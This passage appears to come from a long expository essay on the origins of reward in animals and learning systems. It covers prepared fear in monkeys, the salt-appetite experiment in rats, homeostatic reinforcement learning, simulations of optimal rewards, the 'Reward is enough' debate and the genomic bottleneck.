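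Twenty-two monkeys watched one version or the other over 12 sessions. Before and after the sessions, each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or some flowers to get a treat. Both groups reached quickly at first. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version hesitated and showed signs of fear such as grimacing and clutching the cage, while those that had watched the flower version reached as quickly as before. In a second experiment, 20 monkeys watched films in which another monkey feared either a toy crocodile or a toy rabbit and stayed calm with the other toy. The viewers learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit. They had all seen the same displays of fear, so a general increase in fearfulness doesn't explain the result.

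In related work by the same team, monkeys learned that flowers signalled food about as fast as they learned that toy snakes did, so the flowers were interesting enough to learn about. The monkeys' difficulty was specific to linking flowers with fear.

A prior can produce this pattern without any initial fear. Suppose a companion's panic is 20 times as likely near a real danger as near a harmless object. A monkey that starts with a 10% expectation that snakes are dangerous should move to about 69% after seeing one panic. If it starts at 0.1% for flowers, it should move only to about 2%. After several independent panics, it would eventually come to expect danger from flowers too, but the monkeys saw the same films repeatedly, which gave them little new evidence. So the experiment shows that monkeys learn to fear snakes and crocodiles much more readily than flowers, but not whether they could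 learn to fear flowers from richer experience.

The human evidence is much weaker. In the usual experiment, volunteers see pictures of snakes, spiders or neutral things such as flowers, and get electric shocks with some of them. Researchers measure how much the skin sweats, then stop the shocks and see how long the response lasts. From 1975 onwards, Arne Öhman's laboratory reported that the response lasted longer for snakes and spiders. Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in 2018, found a significant difference in only 10 of 27 tests, and concluded that the effect replicates poorly.

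Del Giudice objected in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that small studies often miss a real effect, so counting significant results is a poor test of whether the effect exists. He corrected a few entries, which brought the count to 11 of 26, and looked at the p-values of the significant results. If there were no effect and journals had published only the chance findings, those values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They were bunched near zero, which suggests a real effect. But the effect is small. Without the studies from Öhman's group, it accounts for only about 1% of the relevant variation, and a study would need roughly 100 to 230 people to detect it reliably. The median study had 54. Del Giudice accepts that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias.

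Even a large and reliable effect would not show where the readiness came from, since adults have heard stories about snakes for years before they are tested. Cook and Mineka add that the sweating may reflect attention more than fear. The questionnaire evidence is also ambiguous. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* (2021) reports less fear of snakes among people with more experience of them, including people who had been bitten. Experience might reduce the fear, but people who are afraid of snakes presumably avoid working with them. The evidence for prepared fear comes mainly from the monkeys.

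### The salt experiment

An experiment with very salty water makes it hard to believe that each event has a fixed reward value for an animal (positive for sugar, negative for shock), although all these departures could occur even if it did.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that led into the mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and the rat then received a squirt of salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it, similar to the way the Brelands' pigs rooted at their coins.

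The rats had never been short of salt. One night the experimenters injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, and the next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. They treated the sugar lever as before and ignored the third one. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, when their tongue movements showed that they now liked it. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

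In the temporal-difference formula, a lever's value is a record of what has followed it. If each squirt of salt counts as −1, the lever's value will be close to −1 after 50 pairings. The formula changes that value only through a prediction error, which depends on what happens after the lever comes out. When the lever first appears on the test day, nothing has followed it yet, so its value is still close to −1 and the rat should back away. The first time the expected salt fails to arrive, the error is roughly 0 − (−1) = +1, and with α at 0.5 the value rises to −0.5. Further trials without salt raise it to −0.25 and so on towards zero. These trials could remove the rat's dislike of the lever, but they could not make the rat want it.

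The rats had never encountered the salt lever while short of sodium. If that counts as a separate situation with its own value, the value would start at zero or carry over from the closest familiar situation, where it is −1.

The rats must have stored something other than a value. The simplest proposal is that they learned to expect a particular taste after the lever, and that an unlearned rule sets the taste's value according to what the body needs at the time. Other experiments support this. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When they first became short of sodium, they sought out the sour or bitter taste, even though it no longer came with salt.

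Robinson and Berridge express the switch by adding a term, log κ, to the stored reward, where κ is 1 in the state the animal trained in and larger during a salt appetite. If the stored reward is −1 and κ is 20, log κ is about 3 and the cue's value rises to about 2, which reproduces the reversal. But κ has to apply to salt alone, because otherwise the third lever would also have gained 3, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain directs the change to the right cue.

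### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more general account. The body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and glucose near a set point, and they define an animal's drive as its overall distance from its set points:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of the i-th quantity, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how steeply drive grows as needs get larger. The reward of an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

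r = D(H) − D(H + K)

K stands for the outcome's effect on the body, such as the amount of sodium it adds. Keramati and Gutkin argue that n should be larger than m, and m larger than 1. Suppose that n = 4, m = 2, and one squirt of salt water adds two units of sodium.

| State of the rat | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium at its set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| One unit short of sodium | 1 | 1 | 0 |
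| Three units short of sodium | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| Three units short of sodium and two units short of energy | 9.8 | 4.1 | +5.7 |

The same squirt can be punishing, neutral or strongly rewarding, depending on the rat. The last row also shows that, under the formula, a pressing need of one kind reduces the reward from satisfying another. Psychologists call the general phenomenon alliesthesia, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the everyday examples of warmth being more pleasant when we are cold and water when we are thirsty.

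This definition of reward doesn't by itself explain the salt experiment. A learner that used reward only to update stored values would have recorded −4 for the lever and backed away on the test day. The rat also has to remember what the lever predicts so that it can recalculate the reward.

Animals don't always manage this. Byrnes's essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts Robinson and Berridge's rats with rats that Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied. While hungry, the latter learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty but not hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Robinson and Berridge also mention studies in which rats learned an action that earned them salt but, once salt-depleted,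 did not perform it until they had tasted salt in that state.

Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt lever came out eight seconds before the squirt, which came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats still had to walk to a dispenser and open its flap. Byrnes thinks the innate rule can respond only to what the animal expects almost immediately. This fits Balleine's observation that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next day he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls. If Byrnes is right, animals use stored values for distant goals and recompute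 the reward only when it is near.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximizes this reward will keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. Suppose one animal's drive falls from 4 straight to 0, while another's rises from 4 to 9 and then falls to 0. Without discounting, the first animal's total reward is 4 and the second's is −5 + 9, which is also 4, so the dangerous detour does not reduce the total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first animal's total is still 4, but the second's is −5 + 0.9 × 9 = 3.1.

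The theory can explain why animals act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, a signal came before each daily injection of alcohol, and the drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated learner with the homeostatic reward acquired the same response. More recently, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) extended the approach to dopamine, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extended it to long-term feeding.

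Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose extending the idea of set points to human ambitions. They point out that nature doesn't award points as a video game does, so an animal has to work out for itself how good an event is. They propose that people learn new set points for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and feel rewarded as they get closer to them. This seems plausible as a description of ambition, but it mostly replaces the question of where rewards come from with the question of where set points come from. Genes can fix a set point for sodium, but it is much less clear what fixes one for status.

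### Specialised signals in the brain

Mice may have something like a set point for company. In Asterisk, Marblestone cites work published in 2025 by Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the hypothalamus that help regulate social contact. Isolation puts a mouse in an unpleasant state, which drives it to seek others and makes it more sociable when it finds them. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit involving other hypothalamic neurons that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. The evolutionary account of the schoolgirl requires built-in social signals of this kind, but these examples only partly support it, because a mouse can want company without caring what other mice think of it.

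Marblestone also cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, in which the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contained a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types. He takes this as a sign that much of the detail evolution built into the brain is in the regions that Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. The finding fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for a large set of rewards, because the same regions control breathing, sleep, body temperature and hormones, which may also need specialised cells.

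Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues. Each kind signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a brain centre for learning associations. A single reward prediction error would need only one such signal, so the fly may be training many separate predictions in parallel.

Songbirds show how elaborate a reward can be. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. The bird gets no food or other outside reward for a good note. Its brain has to remember the song, compare each sound with the right moment in it, and turn the difference into a teaching signal. This signal is strong when the bird practises alone, but when it sings to a mate, the same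 circuits suppress the signal so that the performance stays as it is. As with imprinting, the drive is built in, but its target, here a particular song, comes from experience.

### One value or many

The dopamine prediction-error account is consistent with most of this evidence. Birdsong extends it, since a bird can learn by trial and error with closeness to a remembered song, instead of food, as the reward. Stored values also work well as long as the body's needs stay the same, and experimenters usually make sure they do. Juechems and Summerfield note that researchers typically end a session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for water. The simple formula therefore succeeds partly because of how the experiments are designed, although it does describe much behaviour and many neural recordings.

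A defender of general learning could explain nearly all the findings with one algorithm that takes hunger, thirst and sodium level as inputs and learns which events follow which, at rates that vary with the pairing. Juechems and Summerfield find this strained in some cases. A hamburger loses its appeal for someone who is nervous about an exam or is a committed vegetarian, and they doubt that moods and moral attitudes belong to the learner's environment. This isn't a strong objection, because an algorithm can take any signal as input, including one from elsewhere in the same brain. The harder problem is that somebody, or evolution, has to supply the rule that makes salt good when sodium is low, and different rules for company and for song. A defender who accepts this ends up closer to Byrnes's position than to the behaviourists'.

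The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv question whether the brain computes a single value for each option and picks the highest, as both sides usually assume. They argue that an animal could instead learn directly what to do in each situation, or use rules of thumb that never put food, water and company on a common scale. Neurons whose activity rises with an option's value are only limited evidence against this view, because attention and readiness to act also tend to rise with value.

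Juechems and Summerfield also stress that value has several dimensions, but their model still combines them into one number. Consider an animal that is three units short of water and one unit short of food. If its drive is the straight-line distance from having enough of both, a unit of water gives a reward of 0.93 and a unit of food gives 0.16, so the animal drinks. An animal with no common scale could make the same choice by attending to its largest need first. The salt experiment also fits both views. The lever may have attracted the rats because its value rose from negative to positive, or because a salt appetite and the expectation of salt together trigger approach directly, without the brain computing a value.

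## Why evolution would not use fitness as the reward

In animals, natural selection shaped the rules that make salt rewarding when sodium is low and company rewarding after isolation. Although selection favours fitness, meaning reproductive success, animals want food and sex for their own sake. One might instead expect them to find only fitness rewarding and to learn from experience that food, water and friends lead to it. But people often use contraceptives to have sex without having children, and Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times, although richer parents could presumably have raised more children.

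### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this puzzle into a search that a computer can carry out. They start with a learning agent, a set of worlds it might be born into, and a fitness function that scores its life. The optimal reward is the one that gives the learner the highest fitness on average:

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)], where W ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), W⟩

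Here A is the agent, including its learning rule, senses and memory. R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, each assigning a number to every state it can be in. W is a world drawn at random from P, the probability distribution over possible worlds. The history h is everything that happens in one lifetime when A learns in W with reward function r, and F turns that history into a fitness score. E[F(h)] is the average score over many worlds and lifetimes, and argmax picks the r that makes it highest.

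The problem involves two searches, one inside the other. During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward r, without learning from fitness F. Across many lifetimes, evolution (or a programmer) searches for the r that leads to a high F. The set R of possible rewards includes those that copy fitness, so by definition the best reward does at least as well as they do. Whether it does better depends on the agent and its worlds.

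### An agent that learns to drink

In one simulation, the agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these locations could change between lifetimes but not within one. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After it drank, its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

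The agent used Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for every action in every state. Each lifetime lasted 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned every combination of hunger and thirst a value between −1 and 1. The following function produced the most fitness.

| State | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
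| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A fed agent gets more reward for being thirsty, which looks odd, but the agent was fed so rarely that the researchers left those states out when they analysed thirst. It spent nearly all its time hungry, and in that state being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way.

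Making drinking rewarding can help the agent learn, even though drinking itself adds no fitness. Suppose the water is eight steps from the food. If only meals are rewarding, value spreads back from them one step at a time, as it did from the game to the laughter, so the agent would have to follow the right route about ten times before drinking gained any value. With the thirst penalty, drinking is beneficial immediately. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, so it avoids a total penalty of about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, slightly less than the reward for a meal.

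Fitness was highest with a thirst penalty of 0.04, and only penalties in a narrow range around that did better than ignoring thirst. With a penalty of 0.4, an eight-step walk back from the food while thirsty would add 3.2 in penalties, more than three meals could be worth, so the agent would do better to stay near the water. Under some of the reward functions, agents spent far more of their time not thirsty, but they ate too rarely.

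The simplest fitness-based reward, with a positive value for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly. Making the reward for being hungry slightly negative worked better, probably because the agent starts by valuing every action at about zero. If each step gives a small negative reward, the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which behaviour is best in the long run, but it changed how much the agent ate in one lifetime.

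### Curiosity as a primary reward

Unlike thirst, curiosity meets no obvious bodily need. Psychologists call doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself intrinsic motivation. In 1950, Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. Under Clark Hull's influential drive theory, such curiosity had to be explained as learned, much as the behaviourists explained the schoolgirl's wish for approval.

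Singh, Lewis and colleagues summarise the evidence against Hull's view in a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Learned rewards fade without the primary reward, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar place, and hungry rats will sometimes explore one instead of eating.

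A second simulation shows how selection could favour this. Two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners, and a closed box held food. When the agent opened one, it had a single step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did before then could increase its fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 in most hungry states but −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes mildly attractive. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew where to go and what to do, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

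This reward was specific to boxes, so "curiosity" may be too broad a term for it. The researchers had also allowed rewards to depend on the state of the boxes, and had set the rate at which boxes closed so that running between the two was beneficial. The simulation therefore shows that a reward for play can be useful, but not how often it would be.

The third simulation tested a more general kind of curiosity. A bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned carefully, but it wrongly assumed that its current observations included everything relevant, so it expected worms in places where it had found them before. The candidate rewards combined eating with a novelty bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last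 took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after two steps earns a bonus of 0.5, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With fitness as its reward, the bird usually got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. Only eating counted towards fitness, yet the best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Sex is more directly tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it, and evolution can make either a primary reward.

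### What belongs in the reward

In all three simulations, the best reward reflected what was the same in every world, and the agent had to learn the rest. Drinking made eating possible in every lifetime, so a fixed reward could encourage it, but the agent had to find the water itself. Likewise, selection could have given the schoolgirl a taste for acceptance, but no fixed reward could have accounted for the lunchbox in advance.

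The best reward also depends on the learner's weaknesses. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked would have much less use for a novelty bonus. Engineers sometimes help a slow learner with "shaping rewards", hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. These work like different starting values, so their influence disappears with experience, but both agents need a motive that lasts. In the box world, a hint could wear off before the food arrived, and the bird would go back to planning from its mistaken picture of the corridors.

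Suppose an agent lived practically forever in an unchanging world, sensed everything relevant and had a learning rule that was certain to find the best behaviour. With fitness as its reward, it would eventually behave in the fittest possible way, whether or not thirst was unpleasant. A long life alone wouldn't be enough, because the bird would keep misjudging where the worms were. Even a learner that is sure to succeed makes mistakes along the way, and these count against it because selection acts on its whole life. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who describe this limiting case in terms of knowledge. They argue that it would be better for someone who fully understood how the world works to want only to "maximize the expected number of your descendants" than to care about eating and sex as well.

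Real animals are probably even further from this limit than the simulated ones. The agent on the grid could learn from thousands of meals, each of which added to its fitness. An animal may have only a few offspring, and by the time it could find out how many grandchildren it has, it is too late to learn much from the result.

### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson reach a similar conclusion without simulating any learning. They use a designer as a metaphor for natural selection. The designer chooses a person's utility function, which measures how much the person wants each outcome. A good choice requires both the designer's information from many generations about what is usually good and the person's knowledge of what is going on nearby.

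Suppose you have to decide how far to stay from a polar bear. Let x be the distance you choose and σ the unknown best distance, and let fitness be y = −(x − σ)², so that any error is costly. The inherited estimate of σ is s, and your own estimate, from watching this bear, is t. If the two have independent errors, the best choice is λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the inherited estimate's share of the total precision. Rayo and Robson show that you will choose this distance, without having to know what evolution "learned", if you maximise the expected value of

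U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)](x − s)²

Say the bear looks sleepy and you judge that 40 metres is enough, while the inherited estimate is 100 metres and is three times as precise as yours. Then λ is 0.75, and the best distance is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 40 = 85 metres. If you cared only about fitness, you would stop at 40. With the extra term, which has a weight of 3, getting closer than 100 metres feels bad in itself, and you settle on 85. If λ were zero, the extra term would disappear and fitness alone would be the right goal. Rayo and Robson prove that, under their assumptions about how choices affect fitness, wanting fitness alone is generally not optimal unless the person has all the designer's information.

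They illustrate the point with a hike across Baffin Island, where rivers are more dangerous overall than bears but bears are much more frightening. An inborn fear of bears works well because hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to leave more of that decision to their judgement.

The argument shows that inherited information has to influence behaviour somehow, but not that it has to do so through reward. If you were born believing that bears are very dangerous (a prior, in the terms used earlier), you could care only about fitness and still stop at 85 metres. Rayo and Robson consider this possibility but think it unrealistic. For example, nobody is born knowing that parents with compatible immune systems have healthier children, but there is some evidence that compatible partners smell better to each other. They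 allow that evolution may have used wants instead of beliefs by historical accident.

Rayo and Robson also extend the model to copying. Suppose a second person sees what the first one chose. If the inherited estimate is as precise as each person's own, the second person's choice should shift by two-thirds of a metre for every metre that the first person's choice shifts. If the inherited estimate is nine times as precise, the figure rises to ten-elevenths. Rayo and Robson suggest that this is why Cook and Mineka's monkeys copied a fear of snakes more readily than a fear of flowers. The model predicts a difference in the right direction, but in this example the figure always lies between a half and one, whereas the monkeys that watched the flower film learned no fear at all.

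### Later simulations

In the 2009 and 2010 simulations, the researchers searched for the best reward themselves. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let something like a reward evolve in a simulated population in 1991, although Singh and colleagues note that what evolved was closer to a ready-made value function than to a primary reward.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated agents that were selected only through birth and death. The agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving, and those with more energy lived longer and had more offspring. Each child inherited its parent's numbers for how rewarding food and movement were, with small mutations, but nothing its parent had learned. Both numbers started near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the food reward was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs.

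The reward for movement became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if it works like fatigue and saves energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, although movement wastes energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a liking for movement gets newborns to explore before they have found any food, but also makes adults restless. When food was so dense that agents ate more than four times as much, neither reward evolved much, probably because almost any agent could survive.

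These results fit the idea that selection favours rewards for things that lead to fitness, but they also show that selection need not arrive at a single best set of rewards. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolution has no target to optimise and keeps whatever survives long enough to reproduce. So the argmax in the formula is best read as the direction in which selection pushes, and one shouldn't assume any particular human drive is optimal.

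Engineers now use language models to search for rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states almost the same problem as Singh and colleagues did, with a score for the trained agent in place of reproductive success. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, dropped the fixed score. Language models write and revise a population of reward functions, and an agent trains on each. They keep a reward only if the agent trained on it earns more of it than any other agent does, and more than random behaviour would. With a planner that looked at the whole population, the final behaviours were 1.8 times as diverse as without one. The team then tested libraries of 15 trained agents on ten new tasks in a card game. After 10,000 episodes of learning which agent to use when, a library did better than agents trained on the task from scratch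 for 20,000 episodes. That comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve the library, but it suggests that pursuing varied rewards early can prepare a learner for goals it doesn't yet have, as play did in the box world.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) instead proposes fitness itself as the reward. At each step, an agent would be rewarded for every living agent that shares its genes, in proportion to how many they share. An agent could learn from this more easily than from a count of its descendants at the end of its life. But the earlier simulations suggest that a short-lived learner would do even better if it also had more immediate rewards.

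### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) seem to say that little of this design work is necessary. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social understanding, serve to maximise reward in a complex environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to study tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and start a company. They infer that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

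Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two lines of work hold different things fixed. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that makes a particular learner fittest. *Reward is enough* starts with a reward and assumes a good learner, defined as one that succeeds in maximising that reward. This assumption removes the limits that made fitness such a poor reward for the bird. Satinder Singh is an author of both papers, and the later one cites the earlier work in a footnote and accepts that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal it serves. Silver and colleagues also accept some innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything.

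The disagreement is over how much the choice of reward matters for learners that could actually exist. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners in rich environments will develop general intelligence in practice, whatever the details of the reward. The simulations suggest otherwise, since a change of a few hundredths in one number decided whether a thirst penalty helped, and the bird rewarded only for worms learned almost nothing useful. A defender of the conjecture could fairly reply that these were simple learners in tiny worlds. But Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need, which is the main difficulty for an animal.

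Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go with a reward that was the same as its goal: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. AlphaZero could see the whole board and, unlike an animal with only one life to learn from, could play millions of games against itself. This made it fairly close to the unlimited learner for whom fitness would be enough.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This is partly fair, because if maximising a reward requires some ability, it is trivially true that any agent that maximises it has that ability, and this doesn't explain how an agent would acquire it. The conjecture about what real learners will do is more specific and testable. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object instead to using a single number as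 the reward, which concerns the form of rewards more than their origin.

Another objection is that the same reward should not train every part of a learner. *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of Ned, who is camping in the outback when he hears something scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If the bad experience discouraged everything that led to it, Ned would be less keen on camping, which is sensible, but he would also be less likely to open his eyes or to recognise a spider. Perception therefore needs its own teaching signal, such as whether its predictions come true. Silver and colleagues could accept this point, because they allow a learner to use extra signals of this kind to help it maximise reward. But a working learner still needs more built-in structure than the title of their paper, *Reward Is Enough*, suggests.

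Even if the thesis is right about abilities, it explains little about motives. A pebble collector might come to understand people very well because it needs their help, but it would lose interest in people once machines could gather the pebbles. Likewise, if food were the schoolgirl's only primary reward, a complicated enough playground could still teach her to read her classmates expertly, but she would care what they thought of her only while it affected what she got to eat.

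## How much of a brain the genome can specify

Evolution can build a taste for salt or a wish for acceptance into an animal only if its genes have room for the instructions. The human genome holds far less information than the brain that grows from it. People have used this difference to argue both for a general learner and for many compressed instincts.

### Counting the bits

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, so each carries at most two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion of them, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. Zador estimates that a complete list of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Identifying the target of each synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the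 list would need at least 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without recording how strong each connection is. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, count only the cortex and still get at least 10¹⁵ bits. They and Zador call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough that it could specify every connection in the worm's nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons would take 302² = 91,204 bits, so the genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

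So human genes can't list the brain's connections and must carry rules for making them. A rule can be very short, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which wires a grid of any size. Another kind of rule connects cells according to the molecules on their surfaces. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) makes this point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can generate something. That program can be far shorter than a piece-by-piece description of what it generates.

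Much could still be innate. If a fairly detailed innate drive took 100,000 bits to specify, a thousand of them would take 10⁸ bits, less than 2% of the genome. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, but the count alone gives no reason to think it has run out of space. Genomes can be much larger than ours. Zador points out that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large, and suggests that a small genome may even be an advantage because it favours general rules over details. A human genome 40 times as large would still be about 15,000 times too small for the full list.

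### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. He starts with how much data artificial networks need. One system that answered questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to get as many. Children therefore can't be relying mainly on labelled examples.

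Animals might learn from unlabelled experience, which is much more plentiful than labelled experience. Zador accepts that a powerful way of doing this may exist, but thinks many animals have too little time even for that. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. If learning from labelled or unlabelled experience is too slow, much of this behaviour must be innate.

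This argument is convincing for colts and spiders. It is less convincing for animals that develop slowly, and Zador calls humans an outlier because we spend so long learning. The premise about unlabelled experience has also weakened for perception, because Pandey and colleagues' vision transformers needed so little video.

Zador then explains why selection should favour innate behaviour. Imagine that species X has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while species Y has 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally good, X should win, because more of its young survive the first month and it can reproduce sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues give a formula for such a race:

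p(t+1) = p(t)[1 − k(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is how often it acts correctly, and k sets how dangerous mistakes are. Suppose each step is a day and k is 0.1. A newborn of species X, which acts correctly 98% of the time, has a 94% chance of surviving 30 days. A newborn of species Y, which improves steadily from 50% to 100% over those 30 days, has a chance of just under 50%.

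The result depends heavily on the assumption that the adults are equally good. If Y reached 100% and X stayed at 98% for life, Y would need almost another year to have as large a share still alive as X, but a long-lived species might live long enough for that. Parents who protect their young also make early mistakes less dangerous. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their model doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. Zador expects a mix of innate behavior and learning to win when learning leads to better adult performance. A fruit-eating animal, for example, might inherit a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local ones are.

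The genome has too few bits to list every connection in the brain, so Zador concludes that it encodes wiring rules, which produce both innate behaviour and a scaffold for fast learning. Place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, illustrate the scaffold. A map of these cells appears when young rats first explore outside the nest, but rats form a new map for each new environment. This example supports a good deal of built-in structure, but it doesn't show that most behaviour is innate. Zador's examples establish that some complex behaviour is innate, but they are not a survey of what animals do, and the claim that most behaviour is innate is especially doubtful for people.

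### Passing a network through a small genome

Simple rules like the grid rule build repetitive wiring, and it is less obvious that a compact rule could build something as specific as a spider's ability to make a web. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether compact rules can carry specific abilities by using one neural network as a "genome" for another. The large network does a task. The small one receives labels for two neurons in the large network, written as binary digits, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The procedure is as follows:

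1. Give the large network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to predict those weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's predictions.
4. Train the large network briefly again and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the image experiments.

The aim is to minimize J = E₀(G) + λH(G), where E₀(G) is the large network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the complexity of the genome G, and λ sets how much complexity counts. In practice, the team chose a size for the small network and then reduced the error.

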